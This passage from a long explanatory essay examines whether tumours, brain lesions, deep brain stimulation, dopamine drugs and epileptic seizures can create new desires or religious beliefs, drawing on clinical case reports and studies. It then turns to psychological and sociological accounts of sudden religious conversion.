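Injuries in different places can have similar effects, which led some researchers to ask whether the damaged places are connected. Their method, lesion network mapping, uses scans of healthy people to find which regions are normally connected to the location of each patient's lesion. In *A neural network for religious fundamentalism derived from patients with brain lesions* (2024), Ferguson, Asp and colleagues applied it to 106 of the veterans and 84 patients from Iowa. In both groups, lesions in the more fundamentalist patients tended to connect to the same network, mainly in the right hemisphere. The two groups' maps correlated at 0.82, which measures how similar the maps were, not how much a lesion changes anyone's beliefs. These patients, too, had answered questions about their beliefs only after their injuries.

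Unlike the veterans, the 88 people in an earlier paper on spirituality by Ferguson and colleagues had answered a question about their spirituality both before and after brain surgery. Afterwards, 30 were less spiritual, 29 were more spiritual and 29 had not changed. Some of these changes must be noise. The direction of change was related to which brain network the surgery had disturbed, but the fact of having surgery did not by itself predict whether a patient would become more or less spiritual.

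### When relatives say it is a different person

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, and many patients lose empathy and restraint years before their memory fails. In *Neuroanatomy of the self*, Miller, Seeley and colleagues (2001) reviewed the records of 72 patients and found seven who had changed dramatically in their political, social or religious values or in similar respects. In six of the seven, the disease had mainly affected the right frontal lobe. This is unusually direct evidence that the location of damage matters for values, although doctors had not kept the records for this purpose and about nine in ten patients showed no such change.

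In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed about 250 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. They asked whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change. Changes in moral traits such as honesty and kindness best predicted the relatives' answers, while memory loss made no measurable difference.

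The finding explains why people say that someone like Gage is "no longer" himself, but it is based on relatives' impressions. A woman who stops comforting her grandchildren may no longer care about them, may fail to notice that they are upset, or may be too apathetic to get up. Her family will see a loss of kindness in all three cases. The disease also advances over years, so even a real change in her values would not be abrupt in the sense used here.

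Some of the changes that families report are improvements. For *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*, King, Manzel and colleagues (2020) asked a relative or friend of each of 97 patients to rate the patient's personality. Some patients had become easier to live with, for example less irritable, and this was most consistently linked to damage at the front tip of the frontal lobes and in part of the right dorsolateral area. Schneider and Koenigs also note that Vietnam veterans with ventromedial wounds had lower rates of depression. A calmer or more cheerful person may have the same priorities as before, so these improvements are better evidence of changes in temperament than in values.

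### What the site of an injury predicts

The site of the injury predicts the kind of change moderately well. Damage to both ventromedial areas reliably brings blunted emotion, irritability, poor decisions, tactless behaviour and little insight into any of it. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 people in which trouble with the card game was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage, and trouble with planning and control with damage to other frontal regions. Damage outside the frontal lobes can have the opposite effect on moral judgement. According to *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, patients who had lost both hippocampi, which are essential for memory, were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save others.

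Inferring the location of an injury from a person's behaviour is less reliable. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* lists cases like EVR's after damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the hypothalamus and the front of the temporal lobes.

The content of any new values is much harder to predict, and there is little sign that the site of the injury determines it. An adult with ventromedial damage still acts on the rules he already knows, but less consistently. The veterans came from a culture with one God, and if their wounds made some of them more devout, they felt closer to that same God. Even the dementia patients with right frontal damage did not all adopt the same new creed. A surgeon who knows which tissue must be removed can therefore warn a family that the patient may become tactless or indecisive, but has no basis for predicting what he will come to believe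 in.

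## Can a tumour, an electrode or a drug create a new desire?

Frontal lobe injuries don't seem to determine what a person comes to believe in, but a few patients with brain disorders have developed a specific desire they apparently never had before. A desire is narrower than a value, so these patients may have kept their old priorities. Their cases can still be better evidence about causes than most injuries are, because doctors can remove a tumour, switch off an electrode or stop a drug and see whether the desire goes away.

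### A tumour that grew back

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who had developed a sexual interest in children. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, the man did not remember having abnormal urges for most of his life, but in 2000 he began to collect pornography, much of it showing children and adolescents, and later he made advances to his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police, and a court convicted him. He then failed a rehabilitation programme because he could not stop asking for sexual favours.

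The day before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache. A scan showed an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe, in the orbitofrontal cortex above the eye. After surgeons removed it, his urges faded, he completed a second programme, and he eventually moved back in with his family. About a year later the tumour partly grew back and he started collecting pornography again. A second operation ended the urges once more.

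His improvement after the first operation could have had several causes. He was facing prison and had joined a new programme, and his medicines at some point included a drug that lowers testosterone, according to *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021). But none of these explains why the behaviour came back when the tumour did. If unrelated causes had a one in ten chance of producing each change in his behaviour at the right time, they would match all three events, two operations and a regrowth, only one time in a thousand. The real odds are unknown, and doctors are more likely to publish neat sequences than untidy ones. Still, a change that repeatedly comes and goes with its supposed cause is much harder to dismiss as coincidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

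Pernu and Elzein (2020), in *From Neuroscience to Law*, define a difference-maker as an event without which the effect would not have happened. We cannot observe how a man's life would have gone without his tumour, but removing it twice comes close to testing whether it was a difference-maker.

The sequence doesn't show how the tumour changed his behaviour, though. The tumour may have created a new sexual interest, or it may have removed the restraint that kept an old one hidden, and either could produce the same sequence. Burns told reporters that the tumour might have released existing urges, but that "we just don't know".

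### Created or released?

Since both explanations predict that the behaviour will stop when the cause is gone, researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

| Evidence | If the disorder created a desire | If it weakened restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier interest | Absent | Present, though perhaps secret |
| Other impulses | Mostly under control | Also out of control |
| Choice of target | Specific | Often indiscriminate |
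| Planning | Possible | Usually little |

By these tests, the schoolteacher's tumour clearly weakened his restraint. He propositioned nurses and talked about raping his landlady, so his sexual behaviour was not directed only at children. He also knew that what he was doing was wrong, much as EVR, the patient with frontal damage who made ruinous decisions, knew what a sensible person would do. His moral standards therefore seem to have survived, although he no longer acted on them. It is uncertain whether he had been attracted to children before the tumour. He said he had not, but he was awaiting sentence and had good reason to say so, and the review *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia* suggests that the tumour could have exposed an underlying orientation.

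Neurologists use the term "acquired paedophilia" for sexual behaviour towards children that begins after a brain disorder. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) collected 64 such cases from 29 publications. All but one of the patients were men. The behaviour began at an average age of about 53, whereas lifelong paedophilia usually appears in adolescence or early adulthood. Most patients had also committed other impulsive acts, both sexual and non-sexual, such as exposing themselves or stealing. Joyal concludes that brain disorders cause disinhibition or a general rise in sex drive, and that they don't truly change whom a person is attracted to.

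The problem with this conclusion is that few of the men are known to have had an earlier attraction to children that they could have been restraining. The reports described earlier sexual interests in only 26 cases, and five of those patients (19%) had been attracted to children. The true share may be higher, because some men will have hidden such an attraction from their doctors and families. The information is also missing for more than half the cases, including 24 men from a single 1947 report on the after-effects of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Two of the five men are described in *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances*, which suggests that brain disease can unmask a predisposition by increasing sex drive.

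Joyal also cannot explain why almost all the patients are men. Damage that only weakened restraint should affect women too. A hidden predisposition would explain the difference, because sexual interest in children is rarer in women, but so might testosterone or some other sex difference.

Joyal's account of sexual arousal suggests a way to reconcile the two explanations. In it, inhibition can hold back an act, stop arousal from arising, or make an unsuitable target less attractive. A man who can no longer hold himself back may act on an attraction he has felt for years. But if his brain no longer makes unsuitable targets less attractive, the loss of inhibition may itself cause an attraction he has never felt before.

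Very specific desires are the best candidates for newly created ones, but some look less specific on inspection. *Acquired sexual paraphilia in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2002) describes a man who developed an "obsessive and insatiable desire" to touch women's breasts when the disease inflamed areas including the hypothalamus, a small, deep brain region involved in sexual behaviour. Joyal lists other new behaviour in the same man, including advances to a 12-year-old girl, explicit questions to strangers and chain-smoking.

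Comparing acquired with lifelong paedophilia supports a difference between the two, but it doesn't settle where the desire comes from. Scarpazza and colleagues pooled brain scans of 436 men with lifelong paedophilia and 449 other men, and found no region that differed consistently between the groups. They also mapped the lesions of 19 people with the acquired form. The lesions were in very different places, but 95% were connected to one network, which includes areas involved in controlling impulses and understanding other people. All 19 patients had general trouble controlling their impulses.

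Scarpazza and colleagues argue that hidden urges are a less likely explanation because a patient may have to lose both abilities before such behaviour appears. That doesn't follow, because a man with hidden urges might also need to lose both before he acted on them. The mapping also has weaknesses, because the researchers had to trace several lesions from written descriptions and did not compare the patients' lesions with similar ones in people whose sexual behaviour stayed normal.

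*Acquired Pedophilia* (Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements in successive rounds. The 52 raters included 13 authors of published cases, and most of the others were journal editors. They approved 63 statements, each with at least 75% support in both groups. Two of these were that acquired pedophilia begins in people who have never had a sexual interest in children, and that it is never the only symptom of the brain disorder. But the paper also says that some patients admit to an earlier interest they had never acted on, so the desire may not always be new. The vote is also a weak guide to expert opinion, because only about 7% of the 560 invited editors took part.

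### A taste for Johnny Cash

A harmless new desire is easier to interpret, because nobody has much reason to hide it. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a patient who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, when he was 59, surgeons implanted electrodes to deliver current to his nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that helps process rewards. Within six months his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

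Mr B. had never been a great music lover. For decades he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he played almost nothing else. But when the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

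Stimulation is unlikely to have released a hidden desire, because Mr B. had no reason to restrain a liking for country music. Mantione and colleagues also considered whether the liking was a new obsession, but rejected the idea because he enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety beforehand and wasn't distressed when he couldn't listen. A more plausible alternative is that stimulation affected his taste only indirectly, by making him confident, and that the songs suited his new mood. He called himself "Mr. B. II", and said that when he listened he felt like the hero of a film.

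The reversals suggest that the current affected what he listened to, but they were accidents, and nobody switched the device off without his knowledge to see what he would play. If his anxiety came back whenever the current stopped, that alone might have made him return to familiar songs. The case supports a link between stimulation and desire, but it does not establish that the nucleus accumbens encodes musical taste.

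Mr B.'s doctors could not have predicted from the position of the electrodes that he would want to listen to Johnny Cash. Stimulation may have made him unusually ready to find something rewarding, but it was by chance that he heard Johnny Cash on the radio. He seems to have acquired the desire abruptly, from hearing one song, although the stimulation had been changing his mood for months.

Few stimulated patients report anything so specific. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2015) interviewed 18 patients from one Amsterdam hospital, 6 to 91 months after their operations. The most common change was less anxiety, which many noticed within minutes or hours of getting the right settings. Participants also said they were in better moods, felt more hopeful and confident, and did things without thinking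 them over first. One had begun to consider starting an online shop.

People with compulsions often dislike what they feel driven to do. One participant called their compulsions repulsive and contrary to their own will. When such a person no longer spends hours washing their hands, the change could look like a move from security towards openness to change on Schwartz's circle of values, but they are probably acting on priorities they already had. De Haan and colleagues likewise interpret many of the changes as anxiety giving way to basic trust in the world and in one's own abilities. They chose participants for variety, and sometimes because therapists thought them good at expressing themselves, so the interviews can show what kinds of change occur but not how common each one is.

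### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs

Drugs called dopamine agonists provide evidence from far more people. They imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, by acting on the same receptors. Doctors often prescribe them for Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that produce dopamine and so makes movement slow and stiff. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

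In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Across the whole sample, 5.7% had problems with buying, 5.0% with gambling, 4.3% with binge eating and 3.5% with sexual behaviour. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. If the drugs caused the entire difference, they would account for about six in ten cases among people taking them.

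The survey assessed each patient only once, and doctors had not assigned the drugs at random. Younger patients, for instance, are more likely to receive agonists and may be more prone to gamble anyway. But the link remained after Weintraub and colleagues adjusted for age and other differences. The behaviour also often fades when doctors reduce or stop the drug, which is the same kind of evidence as the schoolteacher's recovery after surgery.

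Dopamine could produce these desires by affecting how people learn. Many dopamine cells fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. The difference is called a prediction error, and the brain seems to use it to revise its expectations, roughly as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

Engineers use similar rules to train machines that learn from rewards. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2004 that Parkinson's patients off their medication learned better from bad outcomes than from good ones, and that medication reversed the pattern. This is likely because the drugs keep stimulating dopamine receptors when dopamine should dip, which weakens the signal that something went badly.

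Suppose a slot machine pays a player £1 on 40% of plays and takes £1 on the other 60%, so that he loses an average of 20p per play. If he learns equally from wins and losses, he will eventually estimate this average correctly. But if a drug halves the effect of every negative prediction error, his estimate will settle at a gain of about 14p, where the upward and downward corrections balance. He may know that casinos make money and still feel drawn to the machine.

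Dopamine also affects how strongly a person is drawn to something at a given moment. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes this "wanting" from "liking", the pleasure a reward gives. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will not seek food and can starve beside it, but their faces show the usual signs of pleasure when an experimenter puts something sweet in their mouths. A drug that increases wanting could therefore lead someone to gamble more without enjoying it more.

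Wanting should weaken soon after a drug leaves the body or a stimulator stops, whereas a learned expectation should last until new experience corrects it. Mr B. returned to the Rolling Stones when his stimulator's battery ran down, which fits a change in wanting better, although he also reported real pleasure in Cash's music.

Agonists often seem to strengthen an existing tendency rather than create a new desire. Weintraub and colleagues found that compulsive behaviour was more common in patients who were younger, unmarried or smokers, or who had a family history of gambling problems. Doctors can use these factors to identify patients at higher risk, although about five in six people taking an agonist had none of the four problems.

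Other cases are harder to explain by an existing tendency. Joyal lists four Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs among the 64 cases of acquired paedophilia, and only one of them had shown an earlier interest in children. One of the other three performed excellently on tests of attention and self-control, and only his sexual behaviour was impulsive. General disinhibition explains his case poorly, although surgeons had also destroyed part of a movement-control area in his brain. In their consensus paper, Scarpazza and colleagues cite animal research that suggests how such a desire could be created. Healthy animals that learned while their dopamine activity was raised seemed to develop lasting sexual responses to immature partners.

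### Losing the desire to smoke

Brain damage can also take a desire away. In 2007 Nasir Naqvi, Antoine Bechara and colleagues compared 19 smokers with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex involved in sensing the state of the body, with 50 smokers who had damage elsewhere. Thirteen of the 19 quit smoking after the injury. Twelve of those quit easily and at once, did not relapse and no longer felt any urge to smoke. Of the 50 others, 19 also quit, but only four did so in this way. One man who had smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day, and had enjoyed them, quit straight after a stroke and said his body had forgotten the urge.

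Weakened restraint cannot explain these results, since a smoker with less self-control should smoke more. The urge itself seems to have gone. However, the researchers relied on patients' memories of quitting, in many cases years later. Their results also don't show that smoking depends on the insula alone. In 2022 Juho Joutsa and colleagues studied 129 people who smoked when they suffered brain damage, and found that the lesions that ended addiction were in various places but tended to connect to the same brain network.

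Stimulation may do something similar. De Haan and colleagues cite case reports of patients who quit smoking or overcame alcohol dependence after surgeons implanted electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, the region where Mr B. received his. These patients lost an old craving while this small region was stimulated, whereas Mr B. gained a new enthusiasm.

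## Do epileptic seizures cause religious conversions?

An epileptic seizure is a burst of abnormal electrical activity in the brain that usually ends within minutes, whereas tumours, electrodes and drugs act on the brain for months or years. If a seizure could make an unbeliever devout, a very short event would have changed how that person lives. Doctors have reported such conversions since the nineteenth century, mostly in people with temporal lobe epilepsy, whose seizures begin in the lobes at the sides of the brain. These lobes contain structures involved in memory and emotion.

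### During, after and between seizures

Neurologists classify religious experiences in epilepsy by when they happen. During a seizure, a patient may feel for seconds or minutes that God is present, or see a holy figure. In the hours or days after a seizure, some patients become psychotic (they lose touch with reality) and may believe that God has given them a mission. Some doctors also think epilepsy can make people more religious all the time. Devinsky and Lai (2008), in *Spirituality and religion in epilepsy*, conclude that many of the conversions in people with epilepsy came in the period after a seizure, and that researchers disagree most about the lasting increase in religiousness.

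Devinsky and Lai report that 1.3% of all epilepsy patients, and 2.2% of those with temporal lobe epilepsy, have had religious experiences after seizures. Both figures appear to come from the same three people. Ogata and Miyakawa (1998), in *Religious experiences in epileptic patients with a focus on ictus-related episodes*, examined 234 Japanese patients and found three, or 1.3%, with religious experiences connected to a seizure. Aaen-Stockdale (2012), in *Neuroscience for the soul*, reports that 137 of the patients had temporal lobe epilepsy. All three were in this group, which gives the 2.2% figure. With so few cases, the true rate in temporal lobe epilepsy could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 6%.

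All three patients had become psychotic after seizures. Ogata and Miyakawa found religious experiences in 27.3% of patients with this kind of psychosis, which would be three out of eleven. Psychosis after a seizure therefore seems to predict religious experience much better than epilepsy alone does.

Only one of the three, a woman who heard the voices of deities, also had a religious experience during a seizure. One patient in 234 is 0.4%, the bottom of the 0.4% to 3.1% range that Devinsky and Lai give for religious experiences during seizures. Later writers sometimes confuse the two rates. For instance, *Isolated Hyperreligiosity in a Patient with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva, 2015) gives 1.3% as the rate during seizures.

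For *Mystical experiences associated with seizures* (2015), Greyson, Broshek and colleagues gave 98 patients at an American epilepsy clinic a standard questionnaire on mystical experience. Fifty-five remembered feeling or perceiving something around the time of a seizure, but none reached the questionnaire creator's suggested threshold for a mystical experience, an average of 4 out of 5. Twenty-seven patients strongly reported that the experience was hard to put into words, but only one strongly reported peace or bliss. Many described fear, flashing lights or odd smells. Scores were unrelated to which lobe or side of the brain the seizures came from. However, neurologists did not refer patients whose psychotic symptoms made their answers unreliable, so the study may have missed some of the patients most likely to have religious experiences.

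Aaen-Stockdale points out that 20% to 60% of the general population report a religious experience, far more than in the epilepsy studies. This comparison is limited because population surveys usually ask about a whole lifetime, whereas the epilepsy studies counted only experiences close to a seizure.

### Dewhurst and Beard's six patients

The best-known evidence that seizures can permanently change people's religion comes from *Sudden Religious Conversions in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (Dewhurst and Beard, 1970), which describes six patients who converted or became fervently religious after seizures. Simpkins, Skidmore and colleagues (2008) summarise the cases in a review for neurologists.

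One man converted from Orthodox Judaism to Christianity. He joined a Pentecostal church, later became a Methodist, and walked the streets with a banner telling people to prepare to meet God. His new faith lasted long enough for him to change denomination, so it was more than a brief psychotic episode.

Another man, a Christian, had elated, heavenly experiences while psychotic after seizures. During the second, he stopped believing that Christ was divine, and he became an agnostic. His case is evidence against the idea that seizures simply make people religious.

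The other four came to believe that they were the Son of God or his special messengers. These beliefs are closer to delusions than to ordinary conversions, and they are weak evidence that the patients' priorities changed. A man who comes to think he is the Son of God may still want the same things as before, such as respect or safety.

It is unclear from surgical cases whether such religiosity depends on continuing seizures. Dewhurst and Beard reported a patient who was still interested in religion after surgeons removed part of the left temporal lobe and the seizures stopped. But Simpkins and colleagues describe a man treated by Devinsky who used to preach to those around him and interrupt group activities to pray. His religious thoughts stopped after an operation on his right temporal lobe ended his seizures.

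We also can't tell from the six patients how often seizures lead to conversion. Dewhurst and Beard called such conversions uncommon, and Aaen-Stockdale counts 17 other studies cited in their paper that reported none. They drew the six from 26 religious patients, who probably belonged to a group of 69 that Beard had described with Eliot Slater in 1963, since 38% of that group, or about 26 people, reported religious or mystical experiences. All 69 had both epilepsy and a psychosis resembling schizophrenia, and Aaen-Stockdale says that Slater and Beard picked cases because they were unusual. About three quarters of the religious patients had temporal lobe epilepsy, roughly the same proportion as in the whole group, so the psychosis could explain their religious experiences just as well as temporal lobe epilepsy could.

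### A revelation recorded in hospital

Most accounts of these conversions rely on what patients remember, but in one case doctors were recording the patient's brain activity during the conversion. *God has sent me to you* (Arzy and Schurr, 2016) describes a 45-year-old factory worker in Jerusalem who had suffered from epilepsy since he was seven. He was an Orthodox Jew who kept the usual rituals without any deep religious feeling. Doctors had reduced his medication so they could observe his seizures on video and by electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

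Eight hours after his last seizure, the patient froze and stared at the ceiling for several minutes. He later said he had felt God approaching. He began to pray, put on his skullcap and shouted that he was addressing the Lord. Then he pulled off the electrodes and went round the department looking for followers, because God had ordered him to bring redemption to the people of Israel. He had no plan but was sure God would provide one. Doctors gave him an antipsychotic drug, and the episode ended within hours.

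Arzy and Schurr compared the EEG from the first minutes of the episode with earlier recordings of the man at rest. A pattern of fast activity, which they traced to the left prefrontal cortex, took up an average of 180 milliseconds of each second during the episode, compared with 3 milliseconds in the earlier recordings. His seizures had started in the right temporal lobe, so the revelation was not simply the seizure continuing in the same place. But they studied only one patient and had no recording of him psychotic without religious thoughts, so the activity could be related to psychosis in general rather than to religion.

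The revelation was abrupt, but it did not last. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva describe a 40-year-old man who stopped taking his epilepsy medication, had a seizure, and then tried to convert hospital staff to Islam. He also recovered quickly, returning to his usual self after three days back on his tablets. His family said he had had similar episodes after missing medication before.

### An atheist who kept her new faith

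The best-documented recent case of a seizure-related belief that lasted is a 53-year-old woman in Madrid. *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith* (Bazarra Castro, Martínez Macho and colleagues, 2026) reports that she had been an atheist with no interest in spirituality. She had headaches and several brief attacks of déjà vu a day, and a scan showed a tumour pressing on her right temporal lobe. Some weeks after she started epilepsy medication, she began to have a different kind of attack once or twice a day, in which she was absolutely certain for several minutes that God existed. She prayed, bought a rosary and took up daily religious practice.

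After surgeons removed most of the tumour, the attacks of certainty and the déjà vu stopped. But she went on praying every day, and her belief became calmer and more reasoned. Unlike the schoolteacher whose sexual urges faded after surgeons removed his tumour, the woman in Madrid did not return to her earlier state, so whatever started her belief was no longer needed to maintain it. Bazarra Castro and colleagues suggest that she had absorbed the intense experiences into her memory and her sense of who she was.

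Her attacks may not have been seizures. A 24-hour recording showed irritation in the right temporal lobe but caught no attack. The medication could have contributed, although she stayed on the same dose after the operation and the attacks did not return. Bazarra Castro and colleagues found that the tumour had squeezed the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between the temporal and frontal lobes. Its volume was 28% smaller than that of the left one. They propose that this helped give her experiences their religious meaning, but they acknowledge that the tumour and swelling could have affected many neighbouring areas. Their paper doesn't state how long they followed her after surgery, so "lasting" may mean months rather than years.

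### Is there an epileptic personality?

If seizures can leave a lasting interest in religion, people with temporal lobe epilepsy might be more religious than others even between seizures. This is one claim behind the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome, named after the neurologists Henri Gastaut and Norman Geschwind. Geschwind's *Behavioural changes in temporal lobe epilepsy* lists its features as a growing concern with religious, moral or philosophical questions, more frequent religious conversions, very detailed writing, reduced sexual interest, and irritability. Other descriptions add "viscosity", a tendency to cling to a topic or conversation.

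The religious part of this description is hard to disprove, because Geschwind counted both conversion and a strongly argued lack of religious feeling as signs of the syndrome. Simpkins and colleagues mention a patient of his who rejected religion because the clergy weren't devout enough. If belief and unbelief both count, the syndrome predicts strong views about religion, whether for or against it.

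In 1977 David Bear and Paul Fedio turned the supposed traits into an 18-part questionnaire. Simpkins and colleagues review their work and later comparisons:

| Researchers | People compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear and Fedio, 1977 | Temporal lobe patients, people with neuromuscular disorders, healthy people | Temporal lobe patients stood out | No patients with other kinds of epilepsy |
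| Follow-up, 1982 | Temporal lobe patients and people with other kinds of epilepsy | Temporal lobe patients scored higher | Later comparisons gave mixed results |
| Trimble and Freeman | 28 religious and 22 non-religious temporal lobe patients, 30 healthy churchgoers | Religious patients scored highest on mystical experience and had more of almost every trait | Religious patients chosen because they were religious |
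| Tucker and colleagues | 76 temporal lobe patients, people with generalised epilepsy, people with non-epileptic attacks | No difference in religiosity | Questionnaire not designed to detect religiosity |

Trimble and Freeman's result suggests that the traits go together in some patients. It can't show that epilepsy makes people religious, because they selected the patients for their religion. Tucker's comparison comes closer to testing that claim and found no difference, although a better questionnaire might have found one.

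Across many studies, Bear and Fedio's questionnaire reliably distinguishes people with epilepsy from healthy people but not from psychiatric patients, so it may be measuring general distress or mental illness. Geschwind himself accepted that people without temporal lobe disease can have the same personality. Dewhurst and Beard also trace an older, social explanation to French doctors, who thought that disability and isolation gave people with epilepsy a greater need for religious consolation.

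The evidence suggests that a minority of people with temporal lobe epilepsy have some of these traits. It doesn't show that the disease produces a standard personality, so doctors have little basis for telling new patients that they are likely to become devout.

### Saint Paul

Some neurologists have also diagnosed epilepsy in past religious figures, including Joan of Arc and Saint Paul. Paul was persecuting Christians when, according to the Acts of the Apostles, a light from heaven shone around him on the road to Damascus, and he fell, heard the voice of Jesus and was blind for three days. He then became Christianity's most influential missionary.

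De Souza, de Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Saint Paul, the Apostle, and the Gastaut-Geschwind syndrome*, argue that Paul probably had temporal lobe epilepsy. On this reading, the light and the fall were a seizure, and the blindness was its after-effect. They connect epilepsy with the "thorn in the flesh" Paul complained of and his account of being carried up to heaven. They also find the syndrome's traits in his letters, including strict morals, sexual abstinence, long lists and a sense of destiny.

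These traits are poor evidence of epilepsy. A missionary's letters to new churches will naturally be religious and moralising, and de Souza and colleagues concede that saints without epilepsy often have a sense of destiny too. Scholars also doubt that Paul wrote six of the thirteen letters that de Souza's team used. Paul was already a zealous Pharisee before Damascus, so a seizure there cannot have caused his religious intensity.

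De Souza and colleagues acknowledge that historians disagree about the diagnosis and that others make a strong case for a mood disorder with psychotic features. No one can settle the diagnosis from a text, because a seizure, a psychotic episode or a vision without any illness could each lead a man to report a light and a voice. It is too late to examine him or question his companions.

### What the seizure supplies

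In the living patients, seizures or their after-effects seem to have produced intense feelings and certainty. Bazarra Castro and colleagues discuss a proposal by Jeffrey Saver and John Rabin that the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and memory, marks some experiences as especially important and real. Abnormal activity there could make an ordinary thought feel that way. This would explain why the woman in Madrid was certain before she had any new argument for God, and perhaps why Dewhurst and Beard's patient was elated as he lost his faith. But Saver and Rabin developed the idea from observations of such patients, so these cases are not an independent test of it.

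The religious content seems to come mostly from the patient's past and surroundings. The man in Jerusalem believed he had to redeem the people of Israel, and the woman in Madrid bought a rosary. Garcia-Santibanez and Sarva report that researchers in Brazil, which has the world's largest Catholic population, saw four of 530 patients make the sign of the cross during seizures. Ogata and Miyakawa's three patients combined Buddhism with Shinto, new Christian sects or folk beliefs. One of them became a shaman, and another went through four religions. Aaen-Stockdale adds that a mother or mother-in-law had strongly influenced the religious life of each of the three.

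Knowing someone's background therefore helps to predict which religion will appear in such an experience, but not whether the person will embrace it, reject it or forget it within a week. A new faith also does not necessarily mean new values. The woman in Madrid may have come to care about tradition, or she may have prayed because she now believed that someone was listening. Her doctors recorded that she prayed, but not whether she changed anything else about how she lived.

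## Are sudden religious conversions really sudden?

Most religious converts have no brain disorder, yet some describe a change as abrupt as any that follows a seizure. "Sudden" can refer to three things. The experience may be sudden, such as a vision or a rush of joy. The commitment may be sudden, as when someone joins a church or gives up drink. Or the person's values may change suddenly, so that within days they care most about something that used to matter little. The first two can happen without the third, as when a teenager weeps at a revival meeting and promises to live for God but has the same priorities a month later.

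### The divided self

William James gave the classic account in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He described conversion as a process, gradual or sudden, in which a divided and unhappy self becomes unified and happy through a firmer hold on religion. In his view, each of us has several groups of ideas and aims, and he called the group we usually act from the "habitual centre" of our personal energy. His example is a president who thinks and behaves like a different man on a camping trip. Nobody calls this a transformation because he soon goes back to work, but if he never went back, he would be a changed person. In a conversion, religious ideas move from the edge of someone's mind to the centre and stay there.

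James thought a conversion could look sudden because much of the preparation happens outside awareness. He compared the mind to a building that has slowly weakened. Habit keeps it standing until a shock or a new idea brings it down, and the mind then settles into a more stable arrangement. (A later section explains attractor models, which express a similar idea mathematically.) The French philosopher Théodore Jouffroy lost his faith in this way. He wrote that he had long since stopped being a Christian but would have been horrified if anyone had told him so.

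James drew heavily on a survey of converts by the psychologist Edwin Starbuck, who distinguished two types of conversion. In the volitional type, a person gradually builds up new habits. In the self-surrender type, relief comes only when the person stops trying, much as a forgotten name may come back once we stop searching for it. James thought the difference was one of degree, because even people who work hard at converting usually have to let go at the end.

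Starbuck also found that young evangelicals usually converted between the ages of 14 and 17. Their guilt and brooding resembled ordinary adolescent turmoil, but were more intense and lasted only about a fifth as long. If Starbuck was right, these conversions mainly sped up a change that most teenagers go through anyway, so they are a poor guide to how adults change, since adults' values are more settled.

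The idea of unconscious preparation is hard to test because a convert's failure to remember any preparation is not evidence against it. James admitted that psychology could not fully explain why an idea becomes central at one moment and not another.

Two of the cases James quotes show why we need to separate the three kinds of suddenness. In 1829 Stephen Bradley went to bed after a revival meeting, feeling indifferent to religion. Within minutes his heart began to race and he felt overwhelming happiness. The next morning he went to talk to his neighbours about religion, which he said nobody could have paid him to do before. The experience was sudden, but Bradley had considered himself a Christian since he was 14, and James knew nothing about his later life.

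The other convert, S. H. Hadley, was a homeless drinker in New York. One Tuesday he swore in a saloon never to drink again and had himself locked up to keep the promise. The following Sunday, at a mission for drunkards, he felt Christ enter his life. His commitment came several days before this decisive experience. He said he never wanted whiskey again, so the sudden change he reported was the loss of a desire. He may already have valued a sober life, since he was ashamed of how he lived. But he then spent years rescuing other drinkers, which suggests a wider change.

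### Friendship before belief

From the 1960s, sociologists increasingly described conversion as gradual and social, and converts as people actively looking for something. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, studied a small group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. It was the early American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. They proposed seven conditions that together lead to conversion:

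| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tension | The person has felt acutely frustrated for a long time |
| Religious outlook | They look to religion for answers, rather than to psychiatry or politics |
| Seeking | They find ordinary churches inadequate and search elsewhere |
| Turning point | An old course of life has just ended or failed, or is about to |
| Bond with members | They become attached to someone in the group |
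| Weak outside ties | Nobody outside the group holds them back |
| Intensive contact | They spend a lot of time with members, which turns belief into active commitment |

Lofland and Stark compared the conditions to a funnel because each one reduces the number of people who might convert. One former soldier, for instance, kept moving between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward and never decided which explanation of his problems to accept.

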